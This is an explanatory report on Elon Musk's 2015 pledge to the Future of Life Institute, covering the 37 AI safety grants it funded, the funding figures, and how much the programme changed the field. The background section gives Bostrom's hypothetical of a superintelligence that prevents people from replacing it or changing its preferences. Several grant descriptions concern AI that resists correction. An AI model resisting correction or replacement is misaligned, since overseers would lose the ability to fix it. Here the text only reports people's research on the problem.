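# Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute and the AI safety grants it funded

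## The January 2015 pledge and what prompted it

On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial. FLI was then a ten-month-old charity run by volunteers. It held an open grant competition and in July 2015 named 37 projects that would share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Four claims about the gift recur: that agreement among AI researchers prompted it, that it paid for the first AI safety grants, that it made the field respectable, and that it shows AI safety to be a billionaires' project. The first claim came from Musk, who gave it as his reason on the day of the pledge.

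### AI safety in 2014 and the founding of FLI

AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing serious harm from them. In 2014, people came to the field with different worries. Some computer scientists were concerned about systems already in use or close to it. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gave the example of a mortgage lender's software that digs so far into an applicant's data that it unintentionally breaks privacy law.

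Others worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a system might carry out a request in a way nobody wanted. If told to make people happy, for example, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* repeated that example. It also gave Bostrom's reason for urgency, that a hostile superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so they would have only one chance to get it right. This makes superintelligence an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

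The institutes that studied the subject were small. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had started in 2005 on a seed grant. The grant covered a few people for three years, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, a non-profit founded in 2000, worked on the mathematics of safe AI goals.

Five people founded FLI in March 2014. Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT, Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Skype. Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, studied language development at an autism research centre in Boston, and Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, according to the participant biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). Krakovna's work on Bayesian models was probably the closest to AI research.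 The founders made up for their limited AI background with a scientific advisory board, which by January 2015 included the AI professors Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the actor Morgan Freeman and Musk.

That board helps explain why so young a group received the money. Musk publicly explained why he was funding the research, but not why he chose FLI over older institutes, so any account of that choice is partly a guess. But he already advised FLI, and in the first days of January it had gathered in one hotel many of the academics and company researchers that a grant programme would need as applicants and allies.

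### From the "demon" remark to the call for applications

Musk was already warning about AI in 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a message quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. That October, at an MIT symposium, he called it "our biggest existential threat" and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of the *Space Odyssey* films, would be like a puppy dog by comparison, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* His best-remembered line was "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like summoning the demon* (2014) also reported his proposed remedy, an international regulatory framework.

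Tegmark later complained about how that remark spread. In a passage of his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, excerpted in the blog post *Too Short for a Blog Post, Too Long for a Tweet 503* (2025), he writes that Musk had talked for an hour about space exploration and mentioned the demon only at the end, in reply to a student's off-topic question.

By October FLI was already preparing its first conference, which the organisers had planned at least six months ahead, according to Popular Science. "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its scientific committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Russell and Rossi. Tallinn paid for it, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University centre he had also co-founded, helped organise it. About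 70 researchers came. FLI invited no reporters and barred participants from repeating one another's statements without permission.

According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the conference spent most of its hours on subjects other than catastrophe, including jobs and economic growth, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and legal liability for autonomous machines. Musk spoke in the late afternoon session on Sunday 4 January, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design until humans can no longer control it. Bostrom, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke alongside him. Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risk for the Open Philanthropy Project, which later co-funded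 the grants, also attended the conference.

FLI circulated an open letter at the conference, according to an Oxford participant's account on a Future of Humanity Institute page (2015). It then published the letter on 11 January, the date given in World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015), though other accounts give 12 January. The more than 150 initial signatories included Musk, Hawking, Norvig, Russell and the DeepMind founders. In four paragraphs, they said AI could bring very large benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, and called for research on how to gain those benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls".

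"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", a twelve-page document, gave the details and divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity concerns whether that specification was the right one. Security deals with attacks, and control with whether people can still correct a system that turned out badly. The document also covered driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs, and near the end it quoted Horvitz on the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

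FLI announced Musk's pledge on Thursday 15 January. Galef (2015) told readers in *January 2015 Newsletter* that applications would open on 22 January. FLI's request for grant proposals asked for an outline of 300 to 1,000 words by 1 March.

### Whether the researchers' letter moved Musk

In the official announcement, Musk noted that leading AI researchers had called AI safety important and said, "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". Siegel (2015) reposted the announcement the same day on the robotics site Robohub, as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*.

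This does not explain why Musk cared about the subject. He had compared AI to nuclear weapons months before the letter appeared. He advised both FLI and CSER, and CSER (2015) described him as its adviser in the headline of its notice about the gift. He had also signed the letter, so the gift supported a statement he had already endorsed. At least one person who publicised the grants that winter attributed the gift partly to Bostrom's book and to the link between AI and existential risk. That is second-hand evidence of Musk's motives, but his own recommendation of the book makes it easy to believe.

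Musk gave a second reason in a video released with the announcement and quoted by Popular Science. He said that some outcomes might be irreversible: "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." This is close to Bostrom's argument and far from the letter's tone. Selman, who had helped write the letter and the research document and had shared the Sunday session with Musk, told the magazine that an AI takeover was one thing a person could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He saw calming the public as one purpose of the letter. Musk and many of the researchers he cited therefore agreed that safety research deserved support, but disagreed about the main reason for it.

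The conference and the letter better explain the form the gift took. Musk had wanted regulation in October, but in January he paid for research, through a competition open to anyone, with most of the money reserved for AI researchers. In between, well-known academics and company scientists had put their names to a list of things worth studying. Tegmark had wanted this. SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Life 3.0* quotes his aim for the Puerto Rico conference as moving the conversation "from worrying to working", towards concrete projects that people could start at once. Musk, who was already alarmed, then had something specific to fund that mainstream researchers had endorsed. No document shows him reasoning this way, but the explanation fits both his earlier alarm and his stated reason.

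FLI was hoping to find a funder when it organised the agreement, and Musk, a likely one, was at the meeting. FLI drafted the letter, hosted the meeting, had Musk on its board and received his money. By the study guide's account, Tegmark regarded finding funds for future projects as the "ultimate moonshot triumph" of the whole effort. The signatures were still genuine, and several of the signatories had no fear of superintelligence at all.

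### When Musk agreed to give

Musk's word "today" dates the commitment to 15 January, but Tegmark's book suggests an earlier date. According to SuperSummary, Tegmark describes the announcement of the donation as the climax of the Puerto Rico conference, which ended ten days before the donation became public.

The two dates are compatible if Tegmark or Musk told the participants in San Juan about the pledge and they kept it to themselves, as the rules of the meeting required. MIRI, several of whose staff had been there, wrote that July in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that it had concluded "in January, shortly after the FLI conference" that funding for its field was about to improve, and had begun preparing to grow. This is weak evidence that the participants knew, since "shortly after" could equally mean the day of the public announcement. CSER's notice says only that the announcement "follows"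 Musk's part in the conference. If the participants did know about the pledge, they kept it secret. The writer at Popular Science interviewed Selman and Krakovna that same week for an article about the letter, and had to add an update when news of the pledge broke, admitting to having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

Musk therefore most likely agreed in principle by 4 or 5 January and committed publicly on the 15th, though this rests mostly on Tegmark's recollection as paraphrased in a study guide. The date matters for the official account because, if Musk decided in San Juan, neither the letter's publication on 11 January nor the later signatures can have influenced him. He would have had in mind the people who attended the conference with him and saw the letter there.

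The gift was also still a promise in January. On 15 January FLI wrote that Musk had "decided to donate", and a week later Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, kept that wording and called the gift a pledge. By 1 February FLI was writing in its newsletter that he had "donated" the money, and Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters that he had "provided" it. Whether he paid the full amount is a separate question.

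### Headlines and reception

Most of the press skipped these distinctions. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) alluded to the *Terminator* films. socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) and The Escapist's *Elon Musk Fears the Robot Apocalypse, Donates $10 Million to Stop it* were similar, and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015) was probably the crudest.

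FLI had described a much drier program. Most of the money would go to AI researchers and the rest to work on AI in economics, law, ethics and policy, with some meetings and outreach. The request for proposals suggested research on making machine learning systems easier to interpret, making statements about a system's behaviour that engineers could rely on, and ensuring that autonomous systems fail gracefully. Reporters often described this accurately later in their articles. The Christian Science Monitor, beneath its "robot uprising" headline, explained that FLI did not want to halt AI research. Jalopnik's writer conceded that the plan was "more nuanced and less fun" than arming the public against robots, but gave the day applications opened as the deadline.

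The headlines exaggerated, but they had some basis. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was at the time, and Musk had talked on video about the end of civilisation. He also announced the gift on Twitter with a joke: "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I".

AI researchers who spoke to the press that winter mostly objected to the alarm and said little about the grants. Krakovna was dismayed that reporters had treated the open letter as if it were only about superintelligence, when FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Oren Etzioni, who signed the letter, thought one-sided coverage of the risks was casting doubt on his field. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, feared claims of extreme danger would confuse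 the public, put off students and investors, and perhaps lead some unstable person to attack researchers. Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, saw a duty to teach people "the difference between Hollywood and reality".

Forum readers were divided along similar lines. A commenter in the games-forum thread *Elon Musk and the dangers of AI* found the Skynet framing ridiculous and supposed that articles have to sell. On Slashdot (2015), a technology news site, one reader objected that only a nematode's nervous system had been modelled faithfully, while another mocked the idea that a distant threat deserves no thought. The warmest response came from LessWrong, a forum where AI risk was a familiar topic. *Slides online from The Future of AI* listed the famous people who had gone to Puerto Rico and looked forward to "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns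 going mainstream".

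## Where the money went and whether these were the first grants

### How FLI chose the 37 projects

In the first round of its grant competition, which opened on 22 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to give away about $6 million of Musk's $10 million. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes two kinds of grant. A project grant, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would pay a small team for up to three years. A centre grant, of up to $1.5 million, would set up a research centre on AI policy and forecasting. Researchers at universities and other non-profits in any country could apply, as could people without an institution if they found one to handle the money.

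Applicants first sent the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a short outline with a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. FLI invited the stronger ones to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May, and outside experts reviewed these for their likely benefit per dollar. FLI wanted to fund research that would otherwise go unfunded, and told applicants that a good candidate for its money would usually be a poor one for the big American science agencies. *An International Request for Proposals*, FLI's page of answers for applicants, ruled out "fishing for money", meaning relabelling an existing research programme to fit the call.

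Nearly 300 teams applied, according to the press release that named the winners, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). They asked for $105 million, and the Future of Life Institute used 16 reviewers, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). About one applicant in eight won a grant.

Open Philanthropy followed the process from the start, in case there were more good proposals than Musk's money could fund. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna back Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Howie Lempel and Dario Amodei read the first-round applications for it. Amodei was then one of its technical advisers and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy concluded that with $6 million FLI would have to reject promising work, and around May it told FLI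 to expect at least $1 million more.

Amodei also joined FLI's review panel while advising Open Philanthropy, which had not yet given any money. In a later review of its grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that he had argued for 11 first-round proposals that would probably have failed without him. Ten of them reached the second round, and four were among the 37 winners.

The panel settled the allocations in late June, and FLI announced them on 1 July. The three largest grants went to projects led by Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, all members of FLI's scientific advisory board. These grants came to $2.1 million, nearly a third of the total. FLI kept its reviewers anonymous, as science funders ordinarily do, so outsiders cannot check how the panel handled such ties. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the panel's meeting, thought the panel had consistently judged proposals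 on their quality, though as a co-funder it was not a neutral observer. The field was also so small that excluding FLI's advisers would have removed some of the best-known candidates.

### How much of the money was Musk's

FLI had up to $7,186,000 to award, with $6 million (about 83%) from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. That would average about $194,000 for each of the 37 projects. The grants in FLI's annual report add up to slightly less, $6,704,830, or about $181,000 each. If all of Open Philanthropy's money was awarded, Musk supplied about 82% of the published grants, so he deserves about the same share of the credit under either total.

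FLI's published totals do not match. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, but the list a few pages later adds up to $6.7 million. FLI's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* has a larger number in its headline, presumably because FLI added Open Philanthropy's grant to Musk's whole pledge.

| Figure | What it counts |
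|---|---|
| About $11 million | Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant |
| $10 million | Musk's pledge, for all rounds |
| $7,186,000 | The most FLI could spend on the 2015 round |
| $7.1 million | FLI's total for the 37 grants in its annual report |
| $6,704,830 | The sum of the 37 grants as FLI listed them |
| $6.5 million | FLI's total for the 37 grants on its current page |

The press release's "about $7 million" is a fair rounding of either the money available or the total of the listed grants. FLI has not explained the $6.5 million figure, which may be what remained after later cuts. The listed amounts were recommendations, and FLI had warned applicants that it would review multi-year grants every year and would probably reduce some and end others.

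Musk supplied roughly five-sixths of the 2015 round, out of the $10 million he had already pledged, but some reports credited him with all of it. eTeknix's *Musk Donates $7 Million to Future of Life Institute* treated the July grants as a second gift on top of the $10 million, which would have made $17 million in six months. Futurism traced the $7 million to Musk's January donation alone. The press release had named both Musk and Open Philanthropy as funders near the top, and Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) and Fortune (2015) also mentioned Open Philanthropy.

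Open Philanthropy's contribution was also less settled on 1 July than the announcement implied. *Future of Life Institute*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, dates the award to August 2015, a month after FLI named the winners.

### The $2 million-a-year rule

Open Philanthropy's contribution mattered more than its 17% share suggests, because the terms of Musk's gift required FLI to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding, and most wanted about the same amount each year.

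Suppose ten projects each need $200,000 a year. Together they use up Musk's $2 million for the first year. If all ten last three years, they use the whole $6 million. If five end after one year, the other five need only $1 million in each of the two remaining years, which leaves $2 million unspent. FLI cannot use that surplus to start more projects in 2015, because it has already committed the first year's allowance.

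If a second funder adds $1 million without that condition, FLI can use it to pay for the five one-year projects. This frees enough of Musk's first-year money to start five more three-year projects. FLI can then fund 15 projects instead of ten and spend $7 million instead of $4 million. In this example, each dollar from the second funder raises total spending by three dollars.

The real effect was probably smaller, because Open Philanthropy also had a cheaper remedy. Lempel helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases to spread a short project's money over a longer period. For instance, a team that wanted $60,000 for one year might accept $20,000 a year for three years.

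FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it (about $2.6 million) on research grants, which fits this account. If FLI kept to Musk's limit, at least $600,000 of the first instalments came from someone else. The limit may also help explain why the published grants total about $480,000 less than the money available.

Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cut-off when it decided to contribute. It did not think all eight would have gone unfunded without its money, since the panel might have trimmed other budgets to fund some of them.

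### What the grants paid for

The largest grant by far, $1.5 million or 22% of the money, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre under Bostrom. It was the most that FLI had offered. In *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news report reposted by the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom said the centre would study the strategic implications of AI systems that surpass people in most fields, and the policies that might reduce the danger.

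The other grants were much smaller. Half of all the grants were for $125,000 or less, and ten of the 32 ordinary project grants were below $100,000, the approximate minimum FLI had given. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

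Several projects aimed to have AI systems learn what people want instead of relying on programmers to specify it. Russell received $342,727 for work on this at Berkeley. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to address a flaw in existing methods, which infer people's preferences from their choices by assuming that they choose the best available option. People procrastinate and plan badly, so these methods will count some of their errors as preferences. Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do, without needing the overseer present each time.

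Other computer scientists worked on problems closer to the AI systems of the time. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received the same amount for work on systems that detect situations their designers did not anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

The panel also backed people who disagreed about method. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for mathematical work, including simple models of an AI that does not resist correction. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to study an AI that rewrites its own code. Such an AI should accept only changes it can trust, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that a sufficiently strong proof system cannot prove its own consistency. The AI therefore has trouble proving that a successor that reasons the same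 way will be safe. Kumar planned to write software to test some partial solutions that existed only on paper. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA thought this approach rested on unrealistic assumptions, and received $196,650 to test self-improving systems through experience instead.

Outside computer science, Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study how people could keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. In economics, Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to study the transition to an economy with advanced AI, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study the threats that AI poses to the financial system. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work.

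AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310, which was most of its budget. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant would pay for about a year of a part-time researcher's work, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

FLI had expected to put roughly 15% of the money into education, but its conference and education grants came to only 7%. The mix of winners was otherwise close to what FLI had described in January. A few of the projects were about superintelligence, but many would have made sense to a researcher who never expected superintelligence.

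### The other $4 million

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in July 2015 that it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme on whichever areas proved most promising. It opened the second round on 20 December 2017 with its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) and named ten winners in July 2018.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the grants, which total $2,000,036. This round was narrower, concentrating on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks as people do. The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for research on governing AI and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a mathematical study of controlling a general AI. Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford received money in both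 rounds.

Conn wrote that both rounds were part of the original $10 million. The published grants from the two rounds, minus Open Philanthropy's contribution, account for about $7.5 million of it, or $8 million if FLI used its full allowance in 2015. Some of the remaining $2 million to $2.5 million may have gone to the meetings and outreach that FLI had planned from the start.

### Whether Musk paid the full $10 million

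Grant announcements do not show how much Musk paid. FLI thanked him for a "generous donation" in its 2015 report and described the 2018 money as donated by him, so he clearly paid a substantial part. The exact amount is hard to determine from tax records because of the way FLI arranged the programme.

FLI ran the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which legally owns the money, while an adviser, in this case FLI, recommends where it should go. Musk's money could therefore go to the community foundation and then to a university without counting as FLI's income.

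FLI told its donors that it had spent $2.9 million on projects in 2015, but ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of FLI's tax returns, puts its expenses for that year at $1.7 million. The most likely reason for the gap is that the fund paid some grants directly.

The same returns show contributions from all donors of $2.1 million in 2015, $3.3 million in 2016, $2.3 million in 2017 and $2.7 million in 2018. These amounts would fit yearly instalments from Musk, but the summaries do not name donors. Of the $10.4 million total, at least $1.5 million probably came from Open Philanthropy, which gave FLI general support in 2017 and 2018 as well as its 2015 grant. Even if all the rest came from Musk, FLI itself had received no more than about $8.9 million from him by the end of 2018. If he had paid the full $10 million by then, some of it must have gone through the fund.

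Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, reported from a tax filing that the Musk Foundation had sent FLI $4 million in 2021. This may have been the missing part of the 2015 pledge, but it could as easily have been a new gift. The payment equals the sum that FLI held back in 2015, but FLI had already awarded half of that sum by 2018, and Alexander did not connect the payment with the pledge.

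These records don't settle whether Musk paid the full $10 million. The Musk Foundation's tax returns for 2015 to 2018 might show the missing payments, since private foundations must list their grants by recipient, but they wouldn't include anything Musk gave in his own name. The safest description is that he pledged $10 million and that FLI awarded about $7.5 million to $8 million of it in two rounds.

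### Whether these were the first AI safety grants

FLI and Open Philanthropy have both called the 2015 round a first, but in different words. FLI's press release called it a "first-of-its-kind" programme, and its annual report called it the "first-ever global research program aimed at keeping AI beneficial". Open Philanthropy called it "the first formal RFP in this field" (a request for proposals, or public invitation to apply for funding). FLI makes the broadest claim on its current website, where *Finances* credits Musk with seed funding for "the world's first academic grant program in AI safety".

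The 2015 grants were not the first money anyone gave for AI safety research, which private donors had been funding for a decade or more. MIRI had depended on donations since 2000, and its backers included the investor Peter Thiel and FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had started on a seed grant, was supporting others on a small scale by the time of FLI's competition. It gave AI Impacts $8,700 to keep going until FLI's money arrived.

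Those earlier donors each gave money to an institute they already trusted. A roboticist or a law professor with an idea about AI safety had no regular way to apply to them. FLI published its topics and deadlines, took applications from strangers and had outside experts compare them. Open Philanthropy's longer description fits best, calling these the first grants "explicitly seeking to fund mainstream academic work on the subject". Rossi, who advised FLI and also won a grant, said the programme filled a gap in international research funding.

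The word "explicitly" also matters, because governments had long paid for research on two of the subjects listed in FLI's call: proving that software meets its specification and protecting computers from attack. Some of the winners could probably have described their work to a government agency without mentioning AI safety. Open Philanthropy itself thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. FLI's competition was new in treating these subjects, along with the control of superintelligence, as parts of a single field.

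"Academic" describes the round less well. Most of the winners worked at universities, but MIRI received $299,310 through two grants, one of them for AI Impacts, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, received $111,757. These grants and the $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre made up more than a quarter of the money, and they went to people whose institutes had been studying the subject with private funding for years.

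Both organisations had paid for or run the programme they were describing, so neither is an impartial source. Still, it was probably the first open, expert-reviewed competition for AI safety research. Musk supplied most of the money for it, but he was not the first to fund the field.

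## Whether the grants made AI safety respectable

Soon after choosing its 37 projects, the Future of Life Institute said in its annual report for 2015 that it was "delighted to have helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream". That claim is so vague that almost no evidence could count against it. A more testable claim is that established AI researchers became more willing after 2015 to work on safety, and to call it that, partly because of the grants.

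### Who credits the grants

Tegmark, FLI's president, wanted to move "from worrying to working", and in his essay *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) he wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". The grants suited this aim, since a researcher who found talk of superintelligence embarrassing could still take money to study how software fails. But Tegmark also had to raise funds, and the annual report that makes the claim ends by thanking donors.

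Open Philanthropy, the second funder, hoped from the start that the competition would build up the field. Its staff had noticed how little mainstream computer scientists engaged with the arguments about AI risk, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a page by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* listed greater "perceived legitimacy and necessity" for safety research among the competition's benefits, but acknowledged uncertainty about their size.

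Open Philanthropy was reviewing its own decision. Daniel Dewey, who supplied many of the judgements, had helped FLI run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him, and FLI staff read the review before it was published. By then Open Philanthropy had also given FLI money for its general work, explaining in *Future of Life Institute general support* that FLI's record had impressed it. Even so, the review expresses much more doubt than anything FLI published, and the doubts deserve more weight than the praise because they went against the reviewers' interests.

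The dates don't fit well with the claim that the grants made AI safety respectable. On 11 April 2015, almost three months before it named any winners, the Future of Life Institute (2015) was pleased that public debate had moved past whether the concerns were legitimate. Its annual report describes the movement as going mainstream by the end of 2015, when most grantees had been at work for only about four months. The report credits the conference, the open letters and the grants together, and one of its examples of growth is a workshop on AI and ethics held that spring. The introduction to a later 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, names the conference and the January letter as the milestones and doesn't mention the grants.

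### What the best-known winners said

Some of the grantees were eminent AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, and Manuela Veloso was a past president. Francesca Rossi was president of the body that runs the main international AI conference. All three gave statements for the press release that Kumar posted.

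Dietterich made the strongest case that his grant was something new. He said early AI programs dealt with "known knowns", such as chess, where the programmer knows everything about the program's world. From the 1980s, researchers used probability to handle "known unknowns", where the program has a list of possibilities but cannot tell which is true. His grant, he said, would begin work on "unknown unknowns", the things a system's designers never thought of. Veloso was glad of the chance to make robots more transparent, and Rossi called the programme "much needed". Two weeks later, Dietterich and Veloso discussed the programme with Tegmark on National Public Radio (Tegmark, 2015, *AI safety research on NPR*).

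This probably mattered to younger researchers, who could now see the president of their professional society accepting money for AI safety and discussing it on the radio. It is weaker evidence that the grants changed anyone's mind. Rossi already advised FLI, grant winners seldom criticise their funder in its press release, and none of the three statements mentions superintelligence. The winners endorsed a kind of safety research close to their existing work.

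Nearly 300 people applied, an impressive number for an unusual subject and a deadline less than six weeks after the call opened. But they applied before FLI had awarded any grants, so the grants cannot have made them willing to apply. Either they were already interested, perhaps more so because of the letter, or the money attracted people who would have applied to any well-funded call in their area. Open Philanthropy also found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than it had expected from FLI's polling of its reviewers.

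### What four of the grants led to

By early 2017, about a year and a half into the work, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. These totals are a poor measure of influence. The acknowledgements in individual papers are more useful because they name the other funders.

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley produced one of the best-known results. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour, and the usual methods assume that the person acts as if no machine were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are, so both do better when the human teaches the robot.

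In their example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumes she is simply acting on her preferences will therefore misread her when she is trying to teach it.

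FLI was one of several funders. The acknowledgements also list a programme of DARPA (the US military's research agency), a second defence contract and two Berkeley centres. The lead author had a National Science Foundation fellowship. Later research continued to use the idea. In experiments reported in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people did better at a shared task with a robot of this kind than with one using the older method. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) still treated the 2016 game as a formal statement of the problem of giving machines the right goals.

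Owain Evans's grant at Oxford supported *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and inferred what they wanted from their choices. It acknowledges FLI funding for all its authors, and funding from DARPA and the US Navy's research office for some of them. It came out in December 2015, about three months after most of the projects began, so Evans and his co-authors had probably started it before the money arrived. The problem is still open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), from Russell's group, studied people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proved that some methods can recover such a person's preferences under certain conditions, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

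The AI Impacts grant was one of the smallest, but it probably helped pay for the best evidence on what AI researchers thought. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The paper acknowledges support from FLI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

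The survey, taken a year after the grants, also included an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI could be dangerous. About 70% of respondents thought it identified at least a moderately important problem, and 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, against 12% who wanted a lower one. But 63% thought the problem less valuable to work on now than other problems in their field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. The survey had no earlier round, so it can't show whether opinion had changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a second survey, from late 2019, which found that researchers contacted for the first time had similar expectations about advanced AI.

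Of all the grants, Paul Christiano's is the easiest to give FLI too much credit for. He co-wrote *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which became far more influential than anything else described here. In the paper's method, a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of a machine's behaviour. A second program learns to predict those choices, and the machine trains on its predictions. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on a set of simulated robot tasks. With 900, gathered in under an hour, it taught a simulated robot to do backflips. AI companies later used the same approach to train chatbots.

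"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind and does not mention FLI as a funder. Both the paper and Christiano's FLI project try to predict a person's judgement. The grant may have given him time to think about this, but nothing in the paper says so, and the paper should not count as a result of Musk's gift.

### What would have happened anyway

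In 2017, Open Philanthropy tried to judge how much the competition had added. It thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that it might have paid for them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. It was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, at least some of which might well have gone ahead anyway. Another eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy thought they would quite possibly have done similar work without FLI. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these groupings, but they suggest that perhaps a third of the grants produced a clear gain.

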